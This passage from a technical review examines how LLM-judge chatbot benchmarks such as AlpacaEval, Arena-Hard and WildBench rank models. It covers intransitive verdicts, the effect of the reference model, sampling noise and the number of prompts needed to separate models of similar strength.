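Averaging over all the prompts, as a leaderboard does, makes the violations much milder. With both orders included, no hard cycle remained among the 20 models, only soft mismatches such as the earlier one, in which GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tied but scored 0.72 and 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus.

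Mismatched margins like these don't always change the order. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) uses a weaker requirement called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A's win rate against C must be at least the larger of those two rates. So if A beats B, A does at least as well as B against every other model.

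A leaderboard with a fixed reference needs this property. As long as the measured win rates have it, a new reference can widen a gap, close it or break a tie, but it can't put B above A. The two OpenAI models are a borderline case, because Xu and colleagues give their win rates to only two decimal places. If GPT-4-Turbo is very slightly ahead of GPT-4o, the three win rates have the property. If the two are exactly tied or GPT-4o is very slightly ahead, the win rates lack it, because GPT-4o should then do at least as well as GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus. Switching the reference from GPT-4o to Claude 3 Opus reverses their order only if GPT-4o is ahead.

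So an actual reversal requires measured win rates that violate strong stochastic transitivity. Such a violation doesn't show that the judge was inconsistent on any prompt. A judge that ranks three models consistently on every prompt can produce one if it ranks them in a different order on each third of the prompts.

| Prompts | Judge's order |
|---|---|
| First third | A, B, C |
| Second third | B, C, A |
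| Last third | C, A, B |

Suppose model A beats B on two thirds of the prompts, B beats C on two thirds, and C beats A on two thirds, but the verdicts on each individual prompt are transitive. The percentage of non-transitive cases is then zero, yet the leaderboard order still depends on the reference. It is C > A > B with A as the reference, A > B > C with B, and B > C > A with C.

This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with prompts as the voters. Models differ in what they are good at, so some of the reordering on AlpacaEval may come from the mix of prompts. Xu and colleagues describe the leaderboard's intransitivity as the sum of intransitive verdicts on single prompts, but it can also arise when the verdicts on each prompt are transitive. A more consistent judge would not remove the intransitivity that comes from the mix of prompts.

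Sampling noise can also reorder close models. Eleven of the 20 models have raw AlpacaEval win rates less than one point from a neighbour's, and four sit between 21.4% and 22.6%. Suppose two candidates truly differ by half a point and the standard error of their difference is 1.5 points. Any one list has a 63% chance of putting the better candidate first. If two lists have independent errors, they disagree about the pair 47% of the time, even with a perfectly transitive judge.

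The soft deviation, averaged over all triples in the leaderboard's table of win rates, was 0.0004. If each verdict were an independent random draw from transitive win rates, the average deviation over n prompts would be roughly 3/(8n) or more, using natural logarithms. For 805 prompts that is 0.00047, slightly above the measured value.

Treating verdicts as independent coin flips exaggerates the noise, because verdicts on the same prompt are related and the judge's preferences are graded. For three equally good models that a judge ranks consistently on each prompt, the same calculation gives 0.00016. Noise could therefore explain a good part of the measured deviation, but we can't tell how much from the published average. When Xu and colleagues kept only one of the four verdicts per comparison, chosen at random, the deviation rose to 0.00054, as we would expect if noise contributes to it.

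Noise is more likely to put candidates in the wrong order when win rates are lopsided. Suppose two candidates are 0.2 apart in Bradley-Terry strength, and each is judged on 805 independent comparisons with the reference. If the reference is as strong as the weaker candidate, they score 50% and 55%, and the chance of ranking them in the wrong order is about 2%. If the reference is 3 units stronger than the weaker candidate, they score 4.7% and 5.7%, and that chance rises to about 19%. The 20 references include models nearly this far apart, since Vicuna 13B wins only 6.7% of its comparisons with GPT-4 Preview.

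To measure how much of the reordering is noise, one could keep one reference, draw fresh samples of prompts, and see how often the resulting lists agree. Xu and colleagues don't report that figure, so we can't tell how much lower their 61% is than the agreement we'd see with sampling noise alone.

Noise does not explain every kind of intransitive choice. Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They simulated how many violations of strong stochastic transitivity a single set of strengths plus random noise would produce. The models produced more than that in nearly all cases, and still did when the wording and order of the question stayed fixed. Chawla and colleagues think such a model switches between several internally consistent orderings, much as the imaginary judge above does from prompt to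 prompt. The result is evidence of real inconsistency in language models, but the items were not chatbot answers, so it does not measure how much of the intransitivity on AlpacaEval comes from that inconsistency.

### Newer judges

Later studies also find intransitivity in judges' verdicts, but they measure it in different ways. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which introduces a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, uses the strictest count, three-way cycles without ties. GPT-4o had a violation rate of 4.7%, while the newer Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5 had rates of 12.2% and 15.3%, so newer judges are not always more transitive.

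Ties cause much of the intransitivity in these judges' verdicts too. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) tested several of the judges on prompts from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. Each judge compared each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if the verdicts differed. With GPT-4o, 11.7% of sets of four answers and 24.3% of sets of five contained a violation of transitivity. The second figure is higher partly because five answers form ten triples, while four answers form only four. Most violations were contradictions among ties.

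Wang and colleagues then added the judge's probabilities for the two orders and took the most probable outcome. This reduced GPT-4o's rates to 2.8% and 6.0%, which means much of the apparent inconsistency came from discarding the probabilities. Training a judge to reason did not help in the one case they tried, where Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1 outputs had violations in 44.6% of sets of four, compared with 20.3% for the ordinary version.

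*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the study closest to the original set-up, reports the most alarming figure, a non-transitivity of 68%. It used AlpacaEval's prompts, answers from models on the AlpacaEval leaderboard and Qwen2.5-Max as judge. The 68% is the share of answers that belong to some loop of preferences, counting a tie as a link in both directions. One long loop can include nearly every answer to a prompt, even if few triples are inconsistent. The judge also gave its reasoning before choosing, which had increased violations for GPT-4-Turbo. For both reasons, the figure can't be compared with the 4% to 8.5% that Xu and colleagues found.

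### Whether averaging is good enough

Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that judges break transitivity on individual prompts, but argue that transitivity is still "sufficiently valid when averaged across the full benchmark", because hundreds of verdicts dilute the occasional cycle. The absence of hard cycles among the 20 models supports this argument, as does the fall in soft deviation from above 0.1 on single prompts to 0.0004 on the leaderboard. Part of that fall comes from how the measure treats very confident verdicts, but the improvement is large.

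Attempts to repair the verdicts support the same conclusion. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. For coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed cycles, but a third to a half of the documents had at least one because eight summaries form 56 triples. Gupta and Kumar then ranked the systems by reversing the fewest preferences needed to remove the cycles. Compared with ranking by win rate, this method agreed with the human ranking on one more of the 28 pairs for one judge, one fewer for another and the same number for the other two.

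Yu and colleagues found something similar when they removed inconsistent preferences from a judge's training data. The judge's non-transitivity fell from 64% to 51%, but its agreement with human annotators improved by only 0.6 percentage points. How often a judge's verdicts form cycles seems to be a poor guide to how often it is wrong.

Cycles are a poor guide to how stable a judge's rankings are. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, point out that a judge could pick a new random order on each run and still produce no cycles within any run. In their tests on housing allocation and emergency triage, Llama produced the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings changed least between runs.

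The case for averaging is weakest for comparisons between models of similar strength, which is where leaderboards are most often used. More prompts reduce random errors, but they don't remove a difference caused by the mix of prompts or a judge's consistent preferences. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results show both effects. On Arena-Hard, rankings from the average reference agreed more with the human ranking as the number of prompts grew, and at about 600 prompts they agreed almost as well as those from a full round-robin. Agreement stayed well below that level for some references, including the strongest model.

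They also reran AlpacaEval with DeepSeek-V3 as judge and 11 models, each serving once as the reference, and compared each resulting ranking with the judge's round-robin ranking. With Mixtral 8x22B or Qwen2 72B as the reference, Kendall's tau was 0.964, meaning one pair out of 55 was in a different order. With GPT-4 Turbo (Preview), apparently AlpacaEval's official reference, it was 0.782, or six pairs. With Falcon 40B, an early open model, it was 0.600, or 11 pairs. Each ranking averaged over the same 805 prompts, so averaging did not remove the effect of the reference.

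## Twenty-two references on Arena-Hard: why the strongest model is a poor yardstick

A reference that wins almost every comparison leaves the candidates' win rates bunched just above zero. Leaderboard operators nonetheless usually look for a strong reference. Arena calls GPT-4-0314, the first Arena-Hard reference, a "strong baseline model", and AlpacaEval's maintainers replaced text-davinci-003 with a stronger model. The main experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues measures how much using too strong a reference harms the evaluation.

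### One round-robin, 22 references

They used the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0 and answers from 22 models, including OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. Five open-weight models served as judges: DeepSeek-V3, two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. Each judge compared all 231 pairs of models on every prompt, for a total of about 866,000 verdicts (231 × 750 × 5).

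Don-Yehiya and colleagues let each model serve once as the reference, as in their smaller AlpacaEval test. They compared each resulting ranking with the same judge's round-robin ranking, a Bradley-Terry fit to all its verdicts. The answers, prompts and judge are identical in both, so any disagreement comes from discarding the comparisons that don't involve the reference. Agreement with the round-robin ranking can't show whether the judge is right, so they also compared the rankings with human scores retrieved in September 2025.

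Kendall's tau formed an inverted U when plotted against the reference's position in the round-robin ranking. References from the middle of the ranking reproduced it best, and those at the top and bottom did worse. The table gives the highest and lowest tau for each judge.

| Judge | Round-robin, best reference | Round-robin, worst reference | Humans, best reference | Humans, worst reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
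| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.983 | 0.844 | 0.562 | 0.371 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.948 | 0.662 | 0.590 | 0.305 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.957 | 0.766 | 0.495 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.965 | 0.801 | 0.505 | 0.295 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.965 | 0.818 | 0.419 | 0.257 |

The paper's tables are not fully consistent on these numbers. A summary table gives the extremes for all five judges, and an appendix lists all 22 references for every judge except DeepSeek-V3. The two tables differ for each of those four judges. The largest gap is for GPT-OSS 120B, whose worst reference has a tau of 0.766 with the round-robin in the summary and 0.662 in the full list. Its worst value with humans is 0.371 in the summary and 0.305 in the full list. The last four rows above use the full lists because they name the reference behind each value. The DeepSeek-V3 row uses the summary, although the paper elsewhere puts o3 at 0.82 for that judge,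 slightly below the summary's minimum of 0.844. The pattern is the same with either set of numbers.

In all four full lists, o3, the strongest model, is the worst reference on both measures. With GPT-OSS 120B as judge, using o3 as the reference puts 39 of the 231 model pairs in a different order from the round-robin, while the best references change six. GPT-4.5 (Preview) does well as a reference with every judge, and its tau is between 0.939 and 0.965 in the full lists.

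The evidence against using the weakest model as the reference is less consistent than the evidence against using the strongest. Llama 4 Maverick is one of the least useful references with DeepSeek-V3 as judge, and it is also poor with the two Qwen3 judges (0.835 and 0.827). But with the two GPT-OSS judges it is better than the average reference (0.922 and 0.905). With GPT-OSS 120B as judge, the three worst references are o3, o4 Mini and o3 Mini High, all OpenAI reasoning models.

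The reference that best reproduces a judge's round-robin ranking isn't always the one that agrees best with humans. With Qwen3 8B as judge, Qwen3 235B is one of the three worst references for reproducing the ranking (0.835) but the best for agreement with humans (0.419). Qwen references also agree comparatively well with humans when GPT-OSS 20B is the judge, so this result is less likely to come from the judge and reference both being Qwen3 models.

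An earlier study with commercial judges also found that strong models made poor references. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used each of 18 models in turn as the reference and compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's. The 12 judges included GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. For most of the strong judges, agreement with Chatbot Arena fell as the reference got stronger. The trend was downward rather than an inverted U, perhaps because the chosen models ranked highly on Chatbot Arena and few were weak enough to lose almost every comparison. Gao and colleagues concluded only that the choice of reference needs more care and more research.

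### Counting the pairs a reference can separate

Suppose a judge ranked the 22 models in the same order on every prompt. A reference with k candidates above it would lose to those k and beat the other 21 − k. The candidates above it would all tie with each other, as would those below it. The reference would therefore separate the pairs with one candidate on each side of it, which is k × (21 − k) of the 210 pairs.

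| Position of the reference | Candidates above it | Pairs separated | Share of 210 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2nd | 1 | 20 | 10% |
| 6th | 5 | 80 | 38% |
| 11th | 10 | 110 | 52% |

The best model is useless as a reference in this case because it beats all 21 candidates on every prompt, so they all score zero. The weakest model is also useless, because all the candidates score 100% against it.

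Real verdicts vary from prompt to prompt, so even o3 tells some candidates apart. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two candidates if the candidates get different verdicts against the reference. On the remaining prompts, the judge's work adds nothing to the comparison between those two. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, they measured these average shares of informative prompts:

| Reference | Informative prompts |
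|---|---|
| o3 | 45.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.2% |
| GPT-4.5 (Preview) | 61.0% |
| o3 Mini | 61.1% |

A share of 61% is impossible if a judge can only record wins and losses. On any single prompt, those verdicts split the 21 candidates into at most two groups, which separates at most 110 pairs, or 52%, so variation between prompts can't raise the share above that limit. A higher share requires more kinds of verdict. A judge that can also declare ties can split the candidates into three groups of seven, which separates 147 pairs, or 70%. Arena-Hard's five labels, which distinguish narrow wins from heavy ones, can separate up to 176 pairs, or 84%.

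The labels also help explain how o3 reaches 45%. A reference might beat any given candidate heavily on 70% of the prompts, beat it narrowly on 20% and lose on 10%. If the verdicts on two candidates are independent, they match with probability 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, so 46% of prompts are informative. If narrow and heavy wins count alike, the verdicts match with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and only 18% of prompts are informative.

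Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted narrow and wide wins alike whenever they fitted the Bradley-Terry model, which ignores margins. They also suggest that a judge with a finer scale might make more prompts informative, which implies that they calculated their shares of informative prompts from the full set of labels. If so, the 45% overstates how much o3's verdicts contribute to a ranking based on wins alone.

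More labels don't necessarily give more information about quality. Gao and colleagues compared a plain choice between two answers with a five-label verdict, using Arena-Hard's prompts, GPT-4-0314 as the reference and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Kendall's tau with Chatbot Arena was 0.82 for the plain choice and 0.78 for the five labels. The conversion they took from Arena-Hard counts a narrow win as two wins and a heavy one as six, so a judge that misuses the strongest label distorts the results a lot. A prompt counts as informative if the verdicts on it differ, whether or not they are right, so a judge that tossed a coin for every comparison would make half of all prompts informative.

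### How much of o3's problem is a shortage of prompts

The measured shares of informative prompts differ too little to explain o3's poor result by themselves. Out of 750 prompts, an average pair of models has about 341 informative ones with o3 as the reference and about 428 with the average reference. Sampling error falls with the square root of that number, so it should be about 12% larger with o3. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the average reference has a tau of 0.92 with the round-robin ranking, which means about nine pairs are out of order. The extra sampling error might add one more, but o3's tau is 0.82, which means about 21 pairs are out of order.

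Part of the gap may come from discarding the margins, which hold most of the information a dominant reference provides. Another part is probably soft intransitivity. The few candidates that beat o3 on a prompt may do so because they are good at something o3 is bad at, which doesn't necessarily make them better overall. More prompts wouldn't remove this mismatch, which may be why rankings that used o3 as the reference still agreed poorly with the human ranking on larger samples.

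### How many prompts a close comparison needs

The Bradley-Terry model makes it possible to say how an informative prompt helps. Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities that candidates A and B beat the reference, and suppose the verdicts are independent wins or losses. On the prompts where the two results differ, the odds that A is the one that won are

p_A(1 − p_B) / (p_B(1 − p_A)) = exp(s_A − s_ref) / exp(s_B − s_ref) = exp(s_A − s_B).

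If A would win 55% of direct comparisons with B, it also gets the better verdict on 55% of the informative prompts, whichever model serves as the reference. In this idealised case, the reference's strength affects only the number of informative prompts. A reference as strong as the two candidates makes about half the prompts informative, while one that is 3 units stronger makes only 9% informative.

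An edge of 55% is 0.2 units of strength, or about 35 Elo points. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many informative prompts a researcher needs to detect it. They allowed a 5% chance of declaring A better when the two are equal, and asked for an 80% chance of detecting the edge if it exists. The standard formula for the sign test, which counts how often each candidate gets the better verdict, then gives

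n = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 617.

Here 1.645 and 0.842 are the standard normal values for the 5% and the 80%, and 0.05 is the edge over an even split.

Only a fraction of the prompts is informative, so a benchmark needs more than 617 prompts to include 617 informative ones. It needs about 1,010 (617 / 0.611) with o3 Mini as the reference and about 1,360 (617 / 0.455) with o3. Arena-Hard v2.0 has 750, which gives it about a 69% chance of detecting a 55% edge with o3 Mini and 58% with o3. The first Arena-Hard, with 500 prompts, and AlpacaEval, with 805, are also too small. A direct comparison between the two candidates would need only 617 prompts, plus replacements for any ties.

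Larger differences take far fewer prompts to detect. For a 60% win rate, or 70 Elo points, the same formula gives 153 informative prompts, or about 250 total prompts with o3 Mini and 340 with o3. A benchmark of 750 prompts can therefore show that a new model clearly beats an old one, but it is too small to settle which of two similar training methods works better.

The figure of 617 is also somewhat low, because it comes from a one-sided test, which assumes the researcher knows in advance which candidate ought to be better. A two-sided test, which allows for either outcome, needs about 780 informative prompts, or 1,280 prompts in total with o3 Mini and 1,720 with o3.

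Other work on evaluation statistics uses the same significance and power levels and similar tests. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates how many questions are needed to compare models on benchmarks with right and wrong answers, at 5% significance and 80% power. It uses McNemar's test, which ignores questions on which both models get the same result, just as the sign test ignores uninformative prompts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a version of McNemar's test for binary verdicts and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for graded ones. Unlike the sign test, the Wilcoxon test also uses the sizes of the differences. Don-Yehiya and colleagues analysed power both with and without those sizes.

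### Picking a reference from ten prompts

A leaderboard operator can't know how informative a reference is before running the evaluation, and a full run is expensive. With 21 candidates and 750 prompts, each reference takes 15,750 judgments. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore tested whether a small pilot could identify a good reference.

For each pilot, they drew 10 prompts and between 3 and 22 models at random, and used only these to estimate the share of informative prompts for each of the 22 possible references. They repeated this 30 times. A pilot with three models requires about 600 judgments. The estimates' correlation with the shares from the full dataset was at least 0.87 for every number of models and at least 0.91 with eight or more. The strongest and weakest models were always among the three least informative references. In the pilot estimates, o3 had the lowest share (42%),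 and GPT-4.5 (Preview) and o3 Mini had the highest (65%).

These correlations seem too high for a single pilot. Three models form only three candidate pairs, so each reference's share is based on at most 30 observations. If the observations are independent, the share's standard error is about nine percentage points, while the true shares of the 22 references have a standard deviation of less than four points. One pilot should therefore produce a correlation of around 0.4. Averaging the estimates over all 30 repetitions before correlating them would cut the error to under two points and raise the expected correlation to 0.91, the value the paper reports for three models.

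If the published figures are such averages, a developer who runs the pilot once with three models and ten prompts could easily pick a poor reference. More prompts or more models would help. But half of the 22 references have shares between 58% and 61%, so the developer only needs to identify and avoid the extremes, not rank the middling references precisely.

Another remedy is to use several references. Don-Yehiya and colleagues started with one random reference, added the others one by one and recomputed the ranking each time. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, tau rose from 0.92 to 1, which it reaches by definition once all 22 models are included. This gain of 0.08 is smaller than the 0.10 difference in tau between using o3 and using a random reference. Replacing a bad reference therefore helps more than adding good ones, and it requires no extra evaluation.

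### Is the reference as important as the judge?

Researchers put much more effort into choosing a judge than into choosing a reference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared how much each choice affects agreement with humans. The round-robin rankings of the best and worst judges, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 8B, had taus of 0.514 and 0.333 with the human ranking, a difference of 0.181. In the paper's summary table, the best and worst references differed by 0.181 to 0.305, depending on the judge. They conclude that the choice of reference matters about as much as the choice of judge, and often more.

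The "often more" is doubtful, because a range tends to grow with the number of options, and the experiment had 22 references but only five judges. Standard deviations allow a fairer comparison, and by this measure the choice of judge matters at least as much as the choice of reference. Across references, the standard deviation of tau with humans was between 0.042 and 0.066 for the four judges with full lists. Across the five judges' round-robin rankings, it was about 0.064, or 0.072 with the usual correction for small samples.

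Much of the range also comes from a single model, o3. In the full lists, the difference between the best and worst reference is between 0.16 and 0.30. Without o3, it falls to between 0.13 and 0.17, which is less than the difference between the judges. Operators tend to pick the strongest model available as the reference, so o3 is the most realistic case in the experiment. It would matter less if they picked references at random, because they would rarely pick the worst one.

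The reference is easier to fix than the judge, because changing it requires neither a better judge nor more judgments. With GPT-OSS 120B as judge, switching from o3 to an average reference raises tau with humans from 0.305 to 0.510. With an average reference, switching the judge from Qwen3 8B to GPT-OSS 120B raises it from 0.343 to 0.510.

Neither change brings the rankings close to the human one. Even the highest value in the full lists, 0.590, leaves 43 of 210 pairs in a different order. (The published values imply that the human ranking covers 21 of the 22 models.)

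### When to use a reference at all, and which one

Even with o3 Mini as the reference, two candidates get the same verdict on 39% of the prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' first advice is therefore to avoid an outside reference where possible.

Many papers on alignment methods don't need an outside reference. If a new training method is compared with a few existing ones, the model trained with the new method can itself be the reference, as long as nobody draws conclusions about how the other methods compare with each other. With up to three models, comparing every pair takes no more comparisons than comparing each model with an outside reference, since three models form three pairs. Four models form six pairs, but a paper may need only some of them, such as the new method against the standard baseline and a cheaper version against the new method, and can report just those win rates.

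When a full ranking is necessary, they recommend using existing leaderboards to rule out the strongest and weakest models as references, then running the pilot and publishing the share of informative prompts with the results. Publishing that share would improve on current practice, because a win rate of 8% against a dominant reference looks as precise as any other number in a table, and readers can't tell how few prompts separated that candidate from its neighbours.

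The advice rests only on verdicts from open-weight judges. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect commercial judges to behave similarly, and Gao and colleagues' results with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o give this some support at the strong end of the scale. There are no comparable results for the newest commercial judges, which might distinguish more finely between two losing answers and so make a strong reference less wasteful.

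Whether a model is "middling" also depends on the pool. In this experiment, GPT-4.5 (Preview) and o3 Mini were good references for a field that ranged from Llama 4 Maverick to o3. In a comparison of only the strongest models, either could be close to the bottom, and a stronger reference would then be better. A fixed reference also loses its place in the middle as new models arrive. Replacing it, as AlpacaEval's maintainers did with text-davinci-003, makes the old and new scores incomparable. A public leaderboard operator who wants to keep using a middling reference will have to accept that break repeatedly or compare every model with both the old and new references for a while.

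## Ranking models of similar strength: AlpacaEval, WildBench and re-scored human votes

Papers on preference optimisation usually train a copy of one base model with each method and report scores a few points apart. In *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), which uses Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 are 48.0% for R-DPO (a variant of DPO), 48.2% for DPO, 49.0% for the paper's own method and 51.9% for SimPO, the highest. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) starts from the same base model and preference data, and its new method beats SimPO by 0.66 points, 26.57% to 25.91%. SimPO's score differs by 26 points between the two papers, about 40 times the lead reported in the second.

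Gaps this small are hard to tell from chance. Even if two variants got different verdicts on only one prompt in five, the standard error of the difference between their raw win rates on 805 prompts would be about 1.6 points. The winner can therefore easily change from one benchmark to another. In *AdaDPO* (2026), the new variant of DPO has the best scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, but plain DPO leads on Arena-Hard by 42.9% to 41.5%, with overlapping 95% intervals. On MT-Bench, the new variant leads by 8.03 to 8.01. The paper doesn't treat the gap on Arena-Hard or MT-Bench as a real difference.

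In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) measured how often AlpacaEval and similar benchmarks rank models of similar strength in the same order as people do. They estimate that more than 90% of recent papers on preference optimisation use AlpacaEval as their only automatic evaluator.

### Agreement on close pairs

Benchmark developers typically validate a benchmark on models of very different strength, so most of the pairs are easy to order. Small-gap tau leaves out the easy pairs. The idea comes from research on automatic summaries. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) studied ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. Over all pairs of systems, Kendall's tau between ROUGE and human judgements was 0.45 on one dataset and 0.73 on another. Papers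 at the time typically reported gains of half a ROUGE point, but for pairs less than half a point apart, tau was only 0.08 on the first dataset and 0 on the second.

Xu, Gaur and colleagues applied the method to chatbot benchmarks, using Chatbot Arena as the human ranking. Small-gap tau is Kendall's tau computed only over pairs of models whose benchmark scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 2 points. Ignoring ties, the share of these pairs that the benchmark puts in the same order as Chatbot Arena is (1 + tau) / 2.

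| Benchmark | All pairs | Gap under 10 | Gap under 5 | Gap under 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.869 | 0.730 | 0.517 | 0.196 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | 0.815 | 0.763 | 0.616 | 0.319 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 0.470 | 0.325 | 0.207 |

For the length-controlled win rate, the share of pairs in the right order falls from 93% to 60%. Xu, Gaur and colleagues chose a threshold of 2 points because papers typically report gains of about that size on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10, so they used a threshold of 0.5 there. Tau on MT-Bench falls from 0.788 to 0.349.

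Length control improves agreement over all pairs but seems to reduce it on close ones. The reduction may be due to chance, which is hard to rule out because the paper doesn't give the number of pairs behind these figures. With 100 independent pairs, the standard error of tau would be about 0.1.

Some of the fall is unavoidable. Every benchmark has some error, and error makes up more of the remaining gaps as the threshold shrinks, so small-gap tau would approach zero for any benchmark at a small enough threshold. It is worrying, though, that tau is already so low for gaps the size of the gains that researchers publish.

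The human ranking has errors too, and models with similar benchmark scores often have similar human ratings. Gao and colleagues therefore kept only pairs whose 95% intervals on Chatbot Arena did not overlap. They also selected close pairs by the gap in human ratings instead of the gap in benchmark scores. Agreement still fell sharply for almost every combination of judge and scoring method, so noise in the human votes can't be the whole explanation. With GPT-4o as judge on AlpacaEval's prompts, tau dropped by about 0.25 when they kept only pairs within roughly 40 rating points, a gap at which people prefer the higher-rated model about 56% of the time.

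Deutsch and colleagues were somewhat reassured that many small gains, each only slightly more likely to be real than not, can still add up to progress over the years. This requires errors that differ from paper to paper. If developers keep selecting methods that score well with the same judge, its errors can accumulate in one direction.

Both chatbot studies tested models with similar scores, but most of these models don't share a base. Variants of one base model could be easier to compare, because they share many traits and the judge's bias towards those traits cancels out. They could also be harder to compare, because preference optimisation often changes length and formatting, which judges tend to reward.

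### Human votes scored against a single reference

Xu, Gaur and colleagues used human votes to study the effect of the reference without a model judge. The votes came from a set of more than 55,000 that LMSYS (2024) had released from Chatbot Arena for a competition to predict human preferences. The researchers used each of the ten models with the most votes in turn as the only reference. For each reference, they kept only the votes that involved it, ranked the other models by their win rates against it, and compared the result with Chatbot Arena's Bradley-Terry ranking.

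| Reference | Votes involving it | Tau with the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1 | 4,136 | 0.583 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 6,165 | 0.575 |
| Vicuna 33B | 3,720 | 0.547 |
| GPT-4-0314 | 4,122 | 0.538 |
| Claude 1 | 3,978 | 0.517 |
| Vicuna 13B | 3,448 | 0.501 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3,545 | 0.497 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 7,083 | 0.470 |
| Claude 2.1 | 5,583 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4 Preview | 7,387 | 0.399 |

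GPT-4 Preview, the reference that AlpacaEval uses, gives the worst ranking. People cast all the votes, so a single reference can distort a ranking even without bias from a model judge.

The size of the distortion is much less certain, because the votes are spread thinly. The dataset covers 64 models, which leaves each of the ten references with an average of 78 votes per opponent. With 78 votes, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, or 39 Elo points. Suppose the models' true ratings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 80 points, and voters are perfectly transitive. The correlation between true and measured ratings would then be

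ρ = 80 / √(80² + 39²) ≈ 0.90.

For normally distributed values, tau equals (2/π) × arcsin ρ, or 0.71 here. With only 20 votes per opponent, tau would be 0.51. Noise could therefore account for most of tau's shortfall from 1, particularly as the votes are unevenly distributed and some opponents never met a given reference.

The total number of votes doesn't explain the differences between references, since the two with the most votes are both in the bottom three. The choice of opponents might explain them. GPT-4 Preview, Claude 2.1 and Mixtral 8x7B all came out in the last two months of 2023, and all three are in the bottom four. They were never compared with models that had left the site by then, so they probably had a different set of opponents from the older references, which may have been harder to rank.

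Unlike AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, Chatbot Arena also doesn't give every model the same prompts. Two candidates are compared with the reference on different users' questions, so one may get harder questions than the other. A fairer test would take an equally large random sample of all the votes, fit the Bradley-Terry model to it and measure how much better the resulting ranking matches the full one. Xu, Gaur and colleagues did not run this comparison.

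They did break the results down by model strength. GPT-4 Preview was poor at ordering models outside the top quarter but better than the other nine references at ordering those within it. References generally did best on models about as strong as themselves. The number of votes alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, which suggests that a strong reference can be the right choice when all the candidates are strong.

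### WildBench's three references

One possible remedy is to use references of different strengths. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 1,024 tasks from real conversations between users and chatbots. It compares each candidate's answers with those of a strong reference (GPT-4 Turbo), a middling one (Claude 3 Haiku) and a weaker one (Llama 2 70B Chat). Lin and colleagues feared that a single reference would make the results noisy and biased.

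The judge is GPT-4 Turbo, so one of the references is again a close relative of the judge or the same model. For each task, the judge receives a checklist of five to ten questions written with GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, analyses both answers and then chooses one of five verdicts. A clear win earns the candidate 1 point, a narrow win 0.5, a tie 0, a narrow loss −0.5 and a clear loss −1. The score against each reference is the average over all tasks, multiplied by 100. The final score, WB-Reward, is the average over the three references. An optional length penalty turns a narrow win into a tie if the winning answer is longer by more than a set number of characters.

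Two models near the top of the leaderboard show how much the reference can matter. These are their scores without the length penalty:

| Candidate | Against GPT-4 Turbo | Against Claude 3 Haiku | Against Llama 2 70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | −19.0 | 31.9 | 50.2 | 21.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | −20.4 | 34.3 | 46.3 | 20.1 |

Llama 3 70B scores higher than Claude 3 Opus against two of the references, but lower against Haiku. Each does relatively well against the weaker model from its own developer, though one pair of models is too few to establish a pattern. Chatbot Arena's voters put Claude 3 Opus ahead by 19 rating points.

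WildBench also reports results for a preference-optimised model on several benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct trained with SimPO had a length-controlled win rate of 44.7%, far above the 34.4% of the much larger Llama 3 70B Instruct. The order was reversed on WildBench, where the two models scored 14.0 and 21.0, and on Arena-Hard, where they scored 33.8% and 41.1%. Lin and colleagues attribute the reversal to AlpacaEval's choice of tasks and its judge prompt. But SimPO improved the model it started from on all three benchmarks, raising its score from 22.9% to 44.7% on AlpacaEval, from 20.6% to 33.8% on Arena-Hard and from −14.6 to 14.0 on WildBench. In this case, the comparison within one base model was more robust than the comparison across models, although a gain of 22 points on AlpacaEval is far larger than most papers report.

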